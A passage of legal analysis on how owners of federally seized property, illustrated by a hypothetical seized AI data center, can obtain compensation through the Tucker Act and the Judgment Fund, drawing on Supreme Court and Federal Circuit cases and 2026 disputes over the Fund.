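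In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension and declined to decide whether it was a taking. It did address whether the firm could later sue for compensation, because 28 U.S.C. 1502 could have barred the suit. Under that statute, the Court of Claims could not hear a claim "growing out of or dependent upon any treaty". The government conceded at oral argument that the statute would not bar the firm's suit, and Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he saw "no jurisdictional obstacle" to it. Because of the concession, the case is weak authority on the treaty clause. It is more useful as a precedent for seizures by emergency order. Carter had relied on general emergency powers that did not provide compensation for a suspended lawsuit, so the firm could seek payment from the United States only under the Tucker Act.

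### Arbitration over pesticide data

Before a company can sell a pesticide, it must submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. Under the federal pesticide law, as Congress amended it in 1978, the EPA could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application. The competitor usually had to offer to pay the company that had submitted the data. If they could not agree on an amount, either could start binding arbitration, and a court could review the award only for fraud or misrepresentation. If the company that had submitted the data refused to take part, it would "forfeit the right to compensation for the use of the data".

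Monsanto sued to stop the EPA and won in the district court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Monsanto Co. v. Acting Adm'r, EPA*, the judge thought the Tucker Act could not help because Congress had meant the payments under the pesticide law to be the only compensation, and because Monsanto would have had to return to the Court of Claims repeatedly as the EPA used its data.

The Supreme Court reversed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Justice Harry Blackmun accepted that trade secrets can be property, and that the EPA might take some of them by using or disclosing data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. But neither the pesticide law nor its legislative history mentioned the Tucker Act, and he would not treat that silence as "an unambiguous intention to withdraw the Tucker Act remedy". He read the forfeiture clause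 as requiring Monsanto to go through arbitration first, after which it could sue the United States for any shortfall. If the EPA's use of the data cost Monsanto $10 million and an arbitrator awarded $6 million, Monsanto could sue for the other $4 million.

This is a generous reading of the word "forfeit", but two features of the law support it. The clause dealt with what a competitor owed Monsanto and did not mention what the government might owe. Congress also provided no payment for data that the EPA disclosed to the public, so arbitration could hardly have been the only remedy for that disclosure.

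Blackmun called arbitration a precondition for a Tucker Act claim, so a company that refused to arbitrate would presumably lose the claim. In *Knick*, the 2019 case about when a takings claim arises, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Congress may require owners to use an administrative procedure before they bring constitutional claims. The Court upheld the arbitration itself in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* in 1985, when Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion rejected an argument that only judges could decide such disputes. Congress could therefore send the owner of a seized data center to a compensation board first and still allow a later suit in the Court of Federal Claims.

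### A limit on payments in the Trails Act

In 1983 Congress amended the National Trails System Act to let towns and private groups turn disused railway lines into trails while keeping them available for future trains. Some neighbors, including the Preseault family in Vermont, claimed that the land should have come back to them when the trains stopped. Congress had said nothing about paying them. Under section 101 of the amendments, authority to make payments under the Act "shall be effective only to such extent or in such amounts" as appropriation acts provided in advance.

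The Preseaults argued from this clause that they could not sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. An owner can use the Act only if Congress authorized the taking. If Congress had authorized no spending beyond its appropriations, they said, it had not authorized any trail that would produce a large claim. Without a way to sue for compensation, the trail itself would be unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990). Justice William Brennan, who had also written the 1974 majority opinion, pointed out that Congress had allowed the conversion of any disused right-of-way, including those whose conversion would give neighbors a claim. Section 101 limited payments under the 1983 amendments, but compensation for a taking is due under the Fifth Amendment. The government pays it under the Tucker Act from the Judgment Fund,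 for which Congress appropriates money separately. Because the Tucker Act already implied a promise to pay, Congress did not need to repeat that promise in each statute.

The Preseaults also relied on committee reports that described the trails program as "low cost". Brennan replied that a general wish to protect the Treasury does not show that Congress unambiguously intended to remove the remedy. It might have meant only that the program would cost less than buying and running the trails itself.

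Clauses like section 101 are common. The Justice Department told the Court about an almost identical one in a 1978 parks law, under which the Federal Circuit had let a landowner sue over a mining ban. It contrasted these clauses with the Hoopa-Yurok Settlement Act of 1988, which divided an Indian reservation in California, expressly delayed Tucker Act payments, and required a report on any final judgments for takings. Congress evidently knew how to change the Tucker Act remedy when it wanted to.

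*Preseault* is the best precedent for an owner whose property the government seizes under an underfunded statute, because the owner's claim would not depend on the appropriation. The sums in *Preseault* were small, however, and the Justice Department relied on this. Many railways owned their land outright, so their neighbors had no claim, and there was no reason to think Congress would have dropped the program if it had considered the cost. Government lawyers could not easily make that argument about seizing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the test Brennan applied, though, cost does not matter unless Congress has also made clear that it intended to close off a Tucker Act suit.

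The Preseaults then sued in the Claims Court, and in 1996 the Federal Circuit held that the trail had taken their property.

### Raisins and the right to review

In 2013 the Supreme Court found that Congress had closed off a Tucker Act suit without mentioning one. A 1949 marketing order let the Agriculture Department require raisin handlers, the businesses that pack and ship raisins, to set aside part of the crop in a reserve. Growers received no payment on delivery for the reserved share, which was 47 percent in the 2002–2003 crop year and 30 percent the next year. They kept only an interest in whatever was left after the reserve's managers sold the raisins and paid their expenses.

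Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew raisins in California, began packing their own crop and the crops of more than 60 other growers, and refused to set any raisins aside. The department ordered them to pay about $484,000 for the missing raisins, $202,600 in penalties and a smaller sum in assessments. The Hornes replied that the government could not fine them for refusing to give up raisins without payment. The Ninth Circuit would not consider this defense because it thought the Hornes could sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The government agreed, arguing that the Hornes should have handed over the raisins and sued afterwards.

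The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2013). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a court must look at a statute's purpose, its whole text and the kind of review it provides. The 1937 law behind the raisin order let handlers challenge an order before the Secretary of Agriculture, and "vested" federal district courts "with jurisdiction" to review the Secretary's ruling. Handlers had to bring even their constitutional objections that way. Thomas called this "a ready avenue" for a takings claim and concluded that it replaced the Tucker Act suit.

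Unlike Blackmun and Brennan, Thomas did not require an unambiguous intention to withdraw the Tucker Act remedy. It is hard to see how the raisin law could have met that requirement, since he cited nothing in it about the Tucker Act. The cases are easier to reconcile by their results. If the Court had found the remedy withdrawn in *Monsanto* or *Preseault*, the owners would have had no source of compensation, and the programs' constitutionality would have been in doubt. The Hornes could still raise the same objection in a different court, which they preferred.

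The ruling was also narrow. In a footnote to *Horne et al. v. Department of Agriculture* (2013), the Supreme Court left open whether a grower who did surrender raisins could sue for compensation. The same program might therefore close off the Tucker Act suit for a packer but not for a grower. In an article also titled *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the law professor John Echeverria called the raisin law a relatively rare example of a statute that withdraws the Tucker Act remedy.

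### Licenses under the Communications Act

The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held in 2005 that raisin handlers could not use the Tucker Act. In 2011 it held the same for owners of property that the government had seized under the drug laws, because those laws have their own procedure for contesting a forfeiture.

Judge Richard Taranto gives the fullest account of it in *Alpine PCS, Inc. v. United States* (2018). In 1996 Alpine bid about $26 million for two wireless licenses from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to be paid in installments. It missed a payment in January 2002, and under FCC rules the licenses lapsed automatically that summer. Alpine spent eight years asking the FCC for relief and then lost in the D.C. Circuit. In 2016 it sued in the Court of Federal Claims for breach of contract and for a taking.

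Under the Communications Act, the "holder" of a license that the FCC has revoked can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Taranto held that Alpine should have raised its takings claim with the FCC and then in that appeal, and could not bring it under the Tucker Act. On the takings claim, the government had argued only that Alpine sued too late.

Alpine had to use the other procedure instead of suing, and it learned this only years after the appeal had ended. This is harsher than *Monsanto*, where the owner had to use the other procedure first but could then sue for any shortfall.

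Taranto limited the ruling to cases where both sides accept that the other procedure could provide everything the Constitution requires. Alpine had said that the FCC could have forgiven its debt, refunded its payments, or given it other spectrum or a voucher for a future auction. Citing the 1974 decision, Taranto added that compensation need not always be in cash. *Alpine* does not settle cases where an agency can only grant or deny a license and has nothing to offer for the loss. The Federal Circuit applied the same approach to a different appeal provision of the Communications Act in *Sandwich Isles Communications v. United States* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Kathleen O'Malley.

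In March 2026, in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (Taranto, 2026), the court rejected the government's argument that the Communications Act closed off a Tucker Act suit by Ligado, a satellite company. The FCC had given Ligado permission in 2020 to offer wireless services on certain frequencies, subject to conditions that included coordination with the military. Ligado alleged that the Defense Department was using those frequencies itself and that several agencies had refused to cooperate. Unlike Alpine, which had attacked an FCC decision, Ligado accepted the FCC's decision and complained about other agencies. The trial judge had also noted that he knew of no law that let the FCC award damages for the military's use of the spectrum.

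The government also argued that Ligado could not recover because its complaint accused the agencies of acting unlawfully, and only an authorized act can be a taking. Taranto answered that officials usually have enough authority for this purpose if they act "within the general scope of their duties", a standard the court had already used in 1998 and 2024. The United States can therefore be liable even if an official exceeds the exact limits of a statute. The opinion is not binding precedent, and the court did not decide whether a license is property but sent that question back to the trial judge.

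### When Congress demands money

Some justices think the presumption should be reversed when Congress orders a company to pay money. Under the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992, former coal companies had to pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern Enterprises had left the coal business in the 1960s, but the government assigned it more than 1,000 retirees and a first annual bill of over $5 million. Eastern sued to avoid paying.

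In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court struck down the Act as it applied to the company. O'Connor wrote for four justices who thought the demand was a taking. They concluded that Congress could not have intended the company to pay and then sue for the money under the Tucker Act. Every dollar the Act collected would then produce a dollar of compensation, and the Treasury would end up paying for the retirees. The four would therefore presume that no Tucker Act suit is available when a statute requires a direct transfer of funds.

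Suppose Congress orders an AI developer to pay $100 million into a fund for monitoring its models. If the order is a taking and the United States pays the developer back, Congress has in effect bought the monitoring itself. If the government seizes a data center instead, it still has the building after the lawsuit, and the owner has been paid for it. O'Connor's point is therefore strong when the statute orders a payment, but it doesn't apply to the data center. Even a suit over the payment would not be pointless, because it would move the cost from the company to taxpayers, and a court could only object that Congress had not wanted that.

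The plurality's view is not binding, because Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote against the Act on due process grounds. He and the four dissenters thought that a general duty to pay money, unconnected to any particular property, was not a taking. But other courts have used the plurality's reasoning. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, when the Hornes asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, they said that five other federal appeals courts let companies raise the Takings Clause against such demands. The Supreme Court then cited the plurality with approval, writing that it would make little sense to have someone pay a fine in one case and sue to recover it in another.

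### A test for drafters

A court that follows these cases will first look in the statute for words about the Tucker Act. If Congress has expressly kept or removed the suit, that largely settles the question. If the statute is silent, the court will ask whether Congress has directed this owner to bring this complaint to another court or agency that can decide the takings claim and compensate the whole loss. If so, the Tucker Act suit is probably barred; otherwise it remains available, however little Congress meant to spend.

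The table applies this to a statute authorizing an agency to seize a data center worth $100 million.

| What Congress writes | Can the owner still use the Tucker Act? |
|---|---|
| The agency may spend no more than $80 million on the seizure. | Yes, for the remaining $20 million. |
| The agency may make payments only as appropriated in advance. | Yes. |
| The owner must first take the claim to a compensation board. | Yes, after the board has ruled. |
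| The owner may appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which can order full payment. | Probably not. |
| The owner may appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which can only uphold or cancel the seizure. | Uncertain, but probably yes for losses that cancellation would not repair. |
| No court may hear a Tucker Act claim for a taking under this Act. | No, unless a court strikes down the clause. |

Congress could create the uncertain case by accident more easily than the others, because it often sends challenges to an agency's orders straight to a court of appeals for a quick decision on whether they are lawful. If the D.C. Circuit canceled the seizure after a year, the owner would get the building back but would have lost a year's income. *Alpine* would close off a Tucker Act suit for that income only if the court or the agency could also compensate the owner for it. The owner would still be wise to raise the takings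 claim in the appeal, since the company in *Alpine* lost its chance by leaving it until later.

### A defense, or an order to stop

If a statute does close off the Tucker Act suit, the consequences depend partly on how the government enforces the statute. The Hornes could defend themselves because the Agriculture Department had to bring a case to make them pay. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the raisin reserve was a taking and excused them from paying for the missing raisins and from the civil penalty. An AI developer could try the same defense if Congress ordered it to hand over its models or pay a daily fine. But this would be risky because, as Thomas noted in 2013, a handler who ignores an order and then loses the constitutional argument owes the full penalty. The defense is useless to a company whose building federal agents have already entered, because there is no fine to contest.

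That company would have to ask for an injunction. In *Hurley*, the farmer Kincaid could not stop the floodway because he could sue for compensation. If Congress removes the right to sue, that reason for refusing an injunction no longer applies. The Justice Department quoted a 1981 Court of Claims decision that described the Tucker Act as a safety net that kept projects "from being stymied by court injunctions". Sovereign immunity would not normally prevent the injunction, because in 1976 Congress waived it for most suits that seek something other than money from federal agencies.

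The majority in *Knick* kept the older rule, but Thomas wrote separately that payment is a prerequisite of the government's power to take property. He rejected the idea that the government may take first and wait for the owner to sue. If a majority adopted his view, an owner might get an injunction even with a Tucker Act suit available. Echeverria noted that the Hornes had argued for something similar in 2013 and that the Court did not reach the point.

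A judge might also stop short of blocking the seizure. Suppose Congress lets a board award up to $80 million for the data center and bars any further suit. The judge could strike down only the bar, so that the agency kept the building and the owner could sue for the other $20 million. The Justice Department argued for a different limit in *Preseault*, where it said that even if Congress had withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy, the trails program would be invalid only where it actually left an owner without full compensation. That argument suits a program covering thousands of railway lines, many of which nobody else had a claim to. It helps a government less when it wants to seize one company, because if that seizure is invalid, the statute has achieved nothing.

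Striking down only the bar would fit the 1974 majority's preference for keeping both the program and the remedy. But Brennan was interpreting an ambiguous statute, and he warned against making Congress pay for something it might have refused to buy. If the bar were clear, judges would have to decide whether Congress would rather pay the full price or give up the building. Unless Congress answered that in the statute, an injunction would be the more cautious choice, because it would leave that decision to Congress.

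An owner who seeks an injunction first can lose the Tucker Act suit, even if Congress never meant to withdraw it. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the owner has an earlier suit pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts. The Federal Circuit (2015) applied this rule to Roca Solida, a Nevada church that accused the government of diverting a stream and flooding its land. The church had first sued in a district court, so it could not yet bring its takings claim, while the deadline of six years from the taking kept running. District courts could not award it more than $10,000 in compensation. Roca Solida (2015) asked the Supreme Court to intervene, quoting a warning from the Federal Circuit decision that these rules together raised "a substantial constitutional question".

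### Suing under the Constitution itself

If Congress closed off the Tucker Act and the owner could not get the building back, the owner might argue that the Fifth Amendment itself gives a right to sue for compensation. The best support is *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). After a flood destroyed a church's retreat camp in a canyon, the county temporarily banned building there. California's courts would not award money for the period before a court struck down such a ban. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires payment for temporary takings too. The federal government had argued, as a friend of the court, that the Constitution does not by its own force let courts award money against a government. Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected this argument in a footnote.

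Read broadly, the footnote would make the Tucker Act unnecessary for takings claims. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), landowners tested that reading by suing Texas directly under the Takings Clause. The state had built a solid concrete barrier along the middle of a highway, and in heavy storms it held back water that flooded their land on one side. Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that earlier decisions do not clearly settle whether owners can sue this way. He noted that constitutional rights do not usually come with their own right to sue, and that the church in *First English* had relied on a state-law claim. The Court left the question open because Texas law gave the owners another way to seek compensation.

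The owner of a federally seized data center would have a harder case than the Texas landowners. The owner would need a right to sue, a way around federal sovereign immunity, and a court with power to hear the claim. In a decision quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the Sixth Circuit thought that a takings claim "arguably does not require a waiver of sovereign immunity", but it dismissed the claim because Congress had limited district courts to claims of $10,000 or less. That limit remains in force. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) sent back a soldier's case against the Army because nobody had established whether he was seeking more than $10,000 in back pay.

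A court could accept the direct claim only by holding that the Fifth Amendment overrides both the immunity and the limit. *First English* contains some language that supports such a holding, but no Supreme Court decision has required the United States to pay after Congress had clearly barred the owner from every court. A judge who found the seizure unconstitutional could instead issue an injunction, a more familiar remedy that requires no money from the Treasury.

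## Where does the money for a judgment come from?

An owner who wins in the Court of Federal Claims gets a judgment that the United States owes a stated sum. The money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, which is a standing law that lets the Treasury pay judgments of any size without a new vote in Congress, not a reserve of money. The Treasury raises the cash by taxing and borrowing, as it does for other spending.

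### From judgment to payment

Suppose the court awards the data center's owner $100 million. The Treasury will not pay until the award is final, so the owner must wait until the government's appeal ends or the government decides not to appeal. The court's clerk and chief judge then certify the judgment to the Secretary of the Treasury under the U.S. Code's *Payment of judgments*.

According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only an authorized federal official, not the owner, may request payment from the bureau, the Treasury office that runs the Fund. The Justice Department, which defended the lawsuit, usually submits the request. The bureau checks that the award is final and monetary, that it belongs to a category in the Judgment Fund statute, and that no other source is legally available to pay it. This usually takes about two weeks. The bureau's online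 form accepts no amount above $99,999,999.99, so the department would have to enter the data center award as two claims.

The bureau does not reconsider whether the court was right. *The Judgment Fund*, a 2013 history by the Congressional Research Service, calls certification and payment "primarily a ministerial function", meaning that officials apply fixed rules with little discretion. If an official refused to process a valid judgment, the owner could ask a court to order the official to process it, and would have a reasonable chance of success because Congress has already permitted the payment.

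The Treasury deducts any overdue debts the owner has to the government from the judgment and pays the owner the rest. Payment ends the owner's claims in the case. Under a 2019 amendment, the Treasury must publish the amount, the claimant's name and a brief account of the facts within 30 days.

The Fund covers only awards of money. If a court instead ordered the agency to return the data center, the agency would have to use its own budget to pay for moving out. GAO's *B-259065* explains that Congress did not intend the Fund to cover the expense of obeying an injunction.

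### When another source is available

Under the U.S. Code's *Judgments, awards, and compromise settlements*, the Fund is available only when "payment is not otherwise provided for". This condition can hurt an owner in a way Congress may not expect.

Suppose Congress appropriates $60 million to compensate the owner of the $100 million data center. The Fund could not pay the other $40 million. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund* page, the Fund cannot be used when another source of money exists, even if that source does not have enough. The agency would have to ask Congress for the rest. The owner could therefore be worse off than if Congress had appropriated nothing for compensation, because the Fund could then have paid the whole $100 million.

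*Preseault*, in which the Supreme Court relied on the Fund, is consistent with this. The clause in that case limited payments under the Trails Act but did not set money aside for the neighbors' claims.

Whether an appropriation makes the Judgment Fund unavailable depends on how specifically it covers the claim. An agency's general operating appropriation is usually not specific enough. But courts have held that the National Park Service must use the Land and Water Conservation Fund to pay for land it condemns, because Congress appropriates that money for buying land.

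The other source can also be a fund that Congress created without thinking of the lawsuit. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules. Congress ended the favorable treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the United States had broken its contracts with three of the buyers. The Treasury asked the Justice Department which account should pay. Congress had created a separate fund to assume "all assets and liabilities" when it abolished the insolvent federal insurer of savings banks. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) concluded that "liabilities" included claims that nobody had yet proved. That fund therefore had to pay whenever the insurer had been a party to the contract, and the Judgment Fund could not.

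A seizure statute could have the same effect by accident. If Congress transferred an AI developer and all liabilities from the takeover to a new federal corporation, the Treasury might conclude that the corporation had to pay the former owners. Their compensation would then depend on the corporation's assets, much as the railroad creditors' compensation would have depended on Conrail's.

### Who bears the cost

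Agencies must reimburse the Fund for contract disputes and for certain discrimination and whistleblower claims, but not for takings. Taxpayers bear the cost of a taking through the general budget, and the agency keeps the property without paying for it from its own appropriation.

In direct condemnation, by contrast, an agency pays for land from its own appropriation. An agency that is short of money therefore has a reason not to file a condemnation case. If it instead occupies the property and waits for the owner to sue, the Fund may pay. Paul Figley, a law professor at American University, makes a similar complaint in *The Judgment Fund* about settlements, which have cost billions of dollars without any financial consequence for the agencies that caused the claims.

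Agencies can still have to pay some legal fees. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States*, the Federal Circuit found that changes to a low-income housing program had taken property from the building owners. The housing department wanted the Fund to pay the owners' legal fees, but the Justice Department concluded that the housing department had to pay them itself. The law that allowed those fees excludes larger companies, so a frontier AI developer could not use it to recover its own.

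Congress could make agencies reimburse the Fund for takings too, which might discourage careless levee projects. Reimbursement would make less sense for a seizure that Congress ordered, because the agency could not avoid the liability and its operating budget would probably be far too small to cover it.

### How Congress paid judgments before 1977

In its first decades, Congress itself decided most claims against the government. People petitioned for payment, and if Congress agreed, it passed a law appropriating the money. Former president John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, complained in the 1830s that private claims took up half of Congress's time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025), only about 6 percent of petitioners got relief, often after years.

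In 1863 Congress gave the Court of Claims power to decide contract claims, and it later added most other non-tort claims. But Congress kept control of payment. Officials reported the judgments to Congress each year, and it usually appropriated money to pay them. A 1933 study found that Congress had paid all but 15 judgments over the previous 70 years. Justice Harlan cited this study in the 1962 opinion that Brennan quoted in footnote 35 of the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases*.

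The record is good evidence that Congress respects court judgments. Congress rejected most claims when it judged them itself, but paid nearly all of those that a court upheld. The record is weaker evidence that Congress would pay a very large award, because refusing to pay a routine judgment would have saved little money and embarrassed Congress.

In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund for judgments of up to $100,000. The House committee expected it to cover more than 98 percent of claims. Congress wanted to save itself work and to pay winners sooner, which would reduce the interest the government owed. In 1961 it extended the Fund to settlements.

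The limit still applied when the Supreme Court heard the railroad case. GAO's *B-180210* (1974), a letter sent eight weeks after the Rail Act took effect, told a federal prosecutor in Pennsylvania that the Fund could pay a $9,749.44 judgment because it was under $100,000. The statute applied the limit to "any one case", so nobody could divide a larger award into smaller payments. A railroad estate that won $770 million for a shortfall would have needed Congress to appropriate the money.

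Congress removed the limit in May 1977, less than two and a half years after the Court's decision, because it had to appropriate money separately for every award above the limit. In 1974 Congress could have left a railroad judgment unpaid by doing nothing, but with the limit gone it can stop a payment only by passing a law, which the President may veto.

### A legal right to the money

The Fund pays debts that some other law has created. Charles Richmond, a Navy welder in San Diego, retired because of poor eyesight and drew a federal disability pension. He wanted to earn more by driving a school bus, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could make without losing the pension. The office gave him an out-of-date rule, and as a result he earned too much and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Federal Circuit held that the government had to pay him because it had misled him.

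The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the pension law denied Richmond the money, so Congress had not appropriated it, and an official's mistake could not change that. He added that a court could not use the Judgment Fund to pay Richmond out of fairness, because the Fund is not "an all-purpose fund for judicial disbursement" and a judgment must rest on a substantive right to compensation.

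Kennedy added that the right must come from "the express terms of a specific statute". Read literally, this would exclude takings, for which the right comes from the Fifth Amendment. But the passage he quoted in support, from an earlier case, lists both the Constitution and statutes as possible sources. Earlier the same year, the Court had also said in *Preseault* that the Fund pays for takings.

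*Richmond* matters more to an owner who relies on an official's promise. Suppose the head of the agency promises the data center's owner $150 million for the $100 million building. Unless the official had authority to make that contract, the owner could recover only the $100 million that the Constitution requires.

### What the Fund has paid

*Understanding the Judgment Fund* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that the Fund paid about $60 billion in 113,969 payments from 2008 to 2025. The average payment was a little over $500,000, but a few kinds of claim account for most of the money. Contract claims made up roughly half of the money, while traffic accidents, the most common claim, made up about 2 percent. The Energy Department and the agency that runs Medicare each accounted for more than $13 billion.

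Judgment Fund payments rose from $1.5 billion to $14.2 billion in 2020, of which $12.6 billion was for contract claims. That April the Supreme Court had held in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* that health insurers could sue for about $12 billion that the Affordable Care Act had promised them. Congress had barred the health department from paying them out of its main accounts but had not barred payment from the Judgment Fund. A bill in Congress against settling the insurers' claims never passed.

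This is better evidence than the 1933 study that the government will pay a large judgment that Congress dislikes. The Fund has no legal maximum, but it has never had to pay for anything like a frontier AI developer. One award for such a company could exceed the Fund's total payments over those 18 years.

Some of the largest recent payments are settlements. In 2026 the government agreed to buy out offshore wind leases, using the Fund to pay about $928 million to TotalEnergies, $765 million to Bluepoint Wind, $129 million to Duke Energy and $112 million to Invenergy. Taxpayers for Common Sense objected that nobody had filed a lawsuit. The Attorney General may settle "imminent" litigation as well as actual cases, but it is unclear whether these agreements qualified.

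In a takeover, the Justice Department could use the same power to agree on a price with an AI developer's owners before they sued and pay it from the Fund, without a judge or Congress reviewing the amount. The Fund may pay a settlement only if it could have paid a judgment in the same case. A genuine taking would meet that condition, but the condition does not prevent the government from paying too much.

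### The "Anti-Weaponization Fund"

The power to settle became a national controversy in May 2026. President Trump had sued the Internal Revenue Service for $10 billion over a leak of his tax information. To settle the case, the Justice Department agreed to create a $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who said the government had targeted them for political reasons. The money would come from the Judgment Fund.

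Critics had warned about this kind of arrangement for years. Figley's article recommended limits on using the Fund for new claims programs that Congress had not created, such as the Obama administration's 2011 program for Hispanic and female farmers. In testimony to a House committee, Figley (2016) called the Fund "an unreviewable source of funds for some Executive Branch initiatives".

Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia temporarily blocked the 2026 plan on May 29, by which time opponents had filed at least four lawsuits (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Pauses Action on Trump's $1.8 Billion Fund Amid Suits*, 2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche then told lawmakers that the plan was dead, but Trump suggested otherwise (Reed, *Senators lead congressional pushback on DOJ anti-weaponization fund*, 2026). In June Brinkema extended the block and told senior officials to declare under penalty of perjury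 that they would not revive the plan. The Justice Department declined (Bramwell, *DOJ Rejects Judge Request to Certify $1.8 Billion 'Weaponization' Fund Nixed*, 2026).

On July 13 Judge Kathleen Williams in Florida, who handled Trump's original lawsuit, ruled that he had "acted in bad faith" and manipulated the courts to seek benefits he could not have won in litigation, according to News From The States' *Judge blasts Trump for using the presidency to 'manipulate' courts* (2026).

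Congress acted more slowly. Roll Call's *Senate clashes over fate of 'anti-weaponization' fund* (2026) reported that on June 16 Senator Chuck Schumer tried to pass a measure blocking the plan, but Senator Bill Hagerty objected. The law professor Samuel Bagenstos described several other bills in *Patching Up "America's Deepest Pocket"*, which the Center for Law and Public Trust published in October. Representative Jamie Raskin's bill would bar settlements and awards to the President, the Vice President, their close relatives, Cabinet members and other political appointees. Senator Elizabeth Warren's would cover fewer people. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Jason Crow introduced a narrower bill, the Drain the Slush Fund Act. All three were still proposals in October 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

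These bills would not affect an ordinary company that won a judgment for a taking, but a broader reform could. CREW's *It's time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund's pockets*, a September 2026 report by an ethics watchdog, suggests that Congress could narrow the power to settle or set limits by year or by case. If a limit of $1 billion per case covered judgments as well as settlements, owners with the largest claims would be in the same position as the railroads in 1974. Congress could avoid this by applying the limit only to settlements, which are more open to abuse because no court has decided what the government owes.

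### If Congress refused to pay

Congress could cap or repeal the Judgment Fund after a seizure. The Fund was created by an ordinary statute, and one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing it. Full repeal is unlikely because it would also stop payments to accident victims and contractors. A more realistic danger is a sentence in a spending bill that bars the Treasury from using the Fund to compensate the owners of one seized company.

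After the Civil War, Congress barred payment of certain claims by people who had supported the rebellion, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban as "entirely within the competency of Congress". More recent bills to block particular payments have failed.

Before a judgment becomes final, Congress may change the law that applies to the case, and sometimes it may take the case away from the courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may not reopen a final judgment. But withholding the money does not reopen the judgment. If Congress did so, the United States would still owe the owner $100 million, but the Treasury would have no permission to pay it.

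The Supreme Court considered a similar position in *Reeside v. Walker* (1851). The holder of a verdict against the United States wanted the Secretary of the Treasury to enter the debt on the department's books. The Court refused, explaining that an entry would not help anyway, because without an appropriation "not a dollar" in the Treasury could be used to pay the claim. Kennedy quoted this passage in *Richmond*.

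An unpaid owner could reply that the claim in *Reeside* did not rest on the Takings Clause. Justice Byron White, joined by Blackmun, wrote separately in *Richmond* that the Court had not decided whether a limit on appropriations is invalid if it violates that clause. He cited *Jacobs v. United States*, a 1933 decision that based the owner's right to payment on the Fifth Amendment itself. White did not answer the question, and the Court has never ordered the Treasury to pay for a taking after Congress refused to appropriate the money.

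The argument is stronger against a restriction than against a repeal. If Congress kept the Fund but excluded one owner, a court could strike down the exclusion. The Treasury would then pay under an appropriation Congress had made, which would respect the Appropriations Clause. If Congress repealed the whole Fund, the court would have to revive the repealed law or order payment without an appropriation. Judges would probably be reluctant to do the first, and *Reeside* is a serious obstacle to the second.

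The owner could also ask for the property back, because the usual reason for refusing an injunction is much weaker when Congress has made clear it will not pay. A judge might then order the agency to leave the building unless Congress provided the money by a certain date. That would pressure Congress without requiring the court to spend anything.

Otherwise the owner would have to lobby Congress, as claimants did before 1863, but would have a court judgment to support the request. Interest should keep accruing in the meantime. But if the agency had already demolished the building, no court order could restore it, and the owner would have to wait for Congress to pay.

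## May officials take property when Congress has appropriated nothing for it?

Suppose an agency head seizes the $100 million data center although Congress has appropriated nothing to pay for it. The owner can sue under the Tucker Act, and the Judgment Fund can pay the award. But the official may still have broken a law that carries criminal penalties, by committing the government to pay money Congress had not provided.

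If an official has authority to take the building but no money to pay for it, the owner still has a right to compensation, though the official may face discipline. If the official has no authority to take the building, the owner may have no claim on the Treasury but can ask a judge to order the agency out.

### The Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act, in the U.S. Code section *Limitations on expending and obligating amounts*, bars officials from spending or committing more than the amount available in an appropriation. It also bars them from involving the government in a contract or obligation to pay money before Congress has appropriated it, "unless authorized by law".

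If Congress has appropriated $60 million for the $100 million data center, an official who seizes it commits the government to $40 million more than Congress appropriated. If Congress has appropriated nothing, the official commits the government to the full price before there is any appropriation. An official who underestimates the price can also break the law, because a court may not set it until years later. For direct condemnation, the Declaration of Taking Act requires the agency head to consider beforehand whether the award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set.

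The exception for obligations "authorized by law" appears only in the ban on advance commitments, but the section's opening words make both prohibitions subject to "any other provision of law". GAO's *Antideficiency Act* therefore applies the exception to both.

According to a Department of Justice opinion, officials who violate the Antideficiency Act face administrative discipline, including suspension without pay and removal from office. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. The Act has no provision canceling the government's debt.

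The Act would be almost useless for property if officials could count the Judgment Fund as money available for a taking, because the Fund is an appropriation without a limit and no taking could exceed it. An agency that had asked Congress for a building and been refused could seize the building and leave the owner to collect from the Fund.

### A debt without an appropriation

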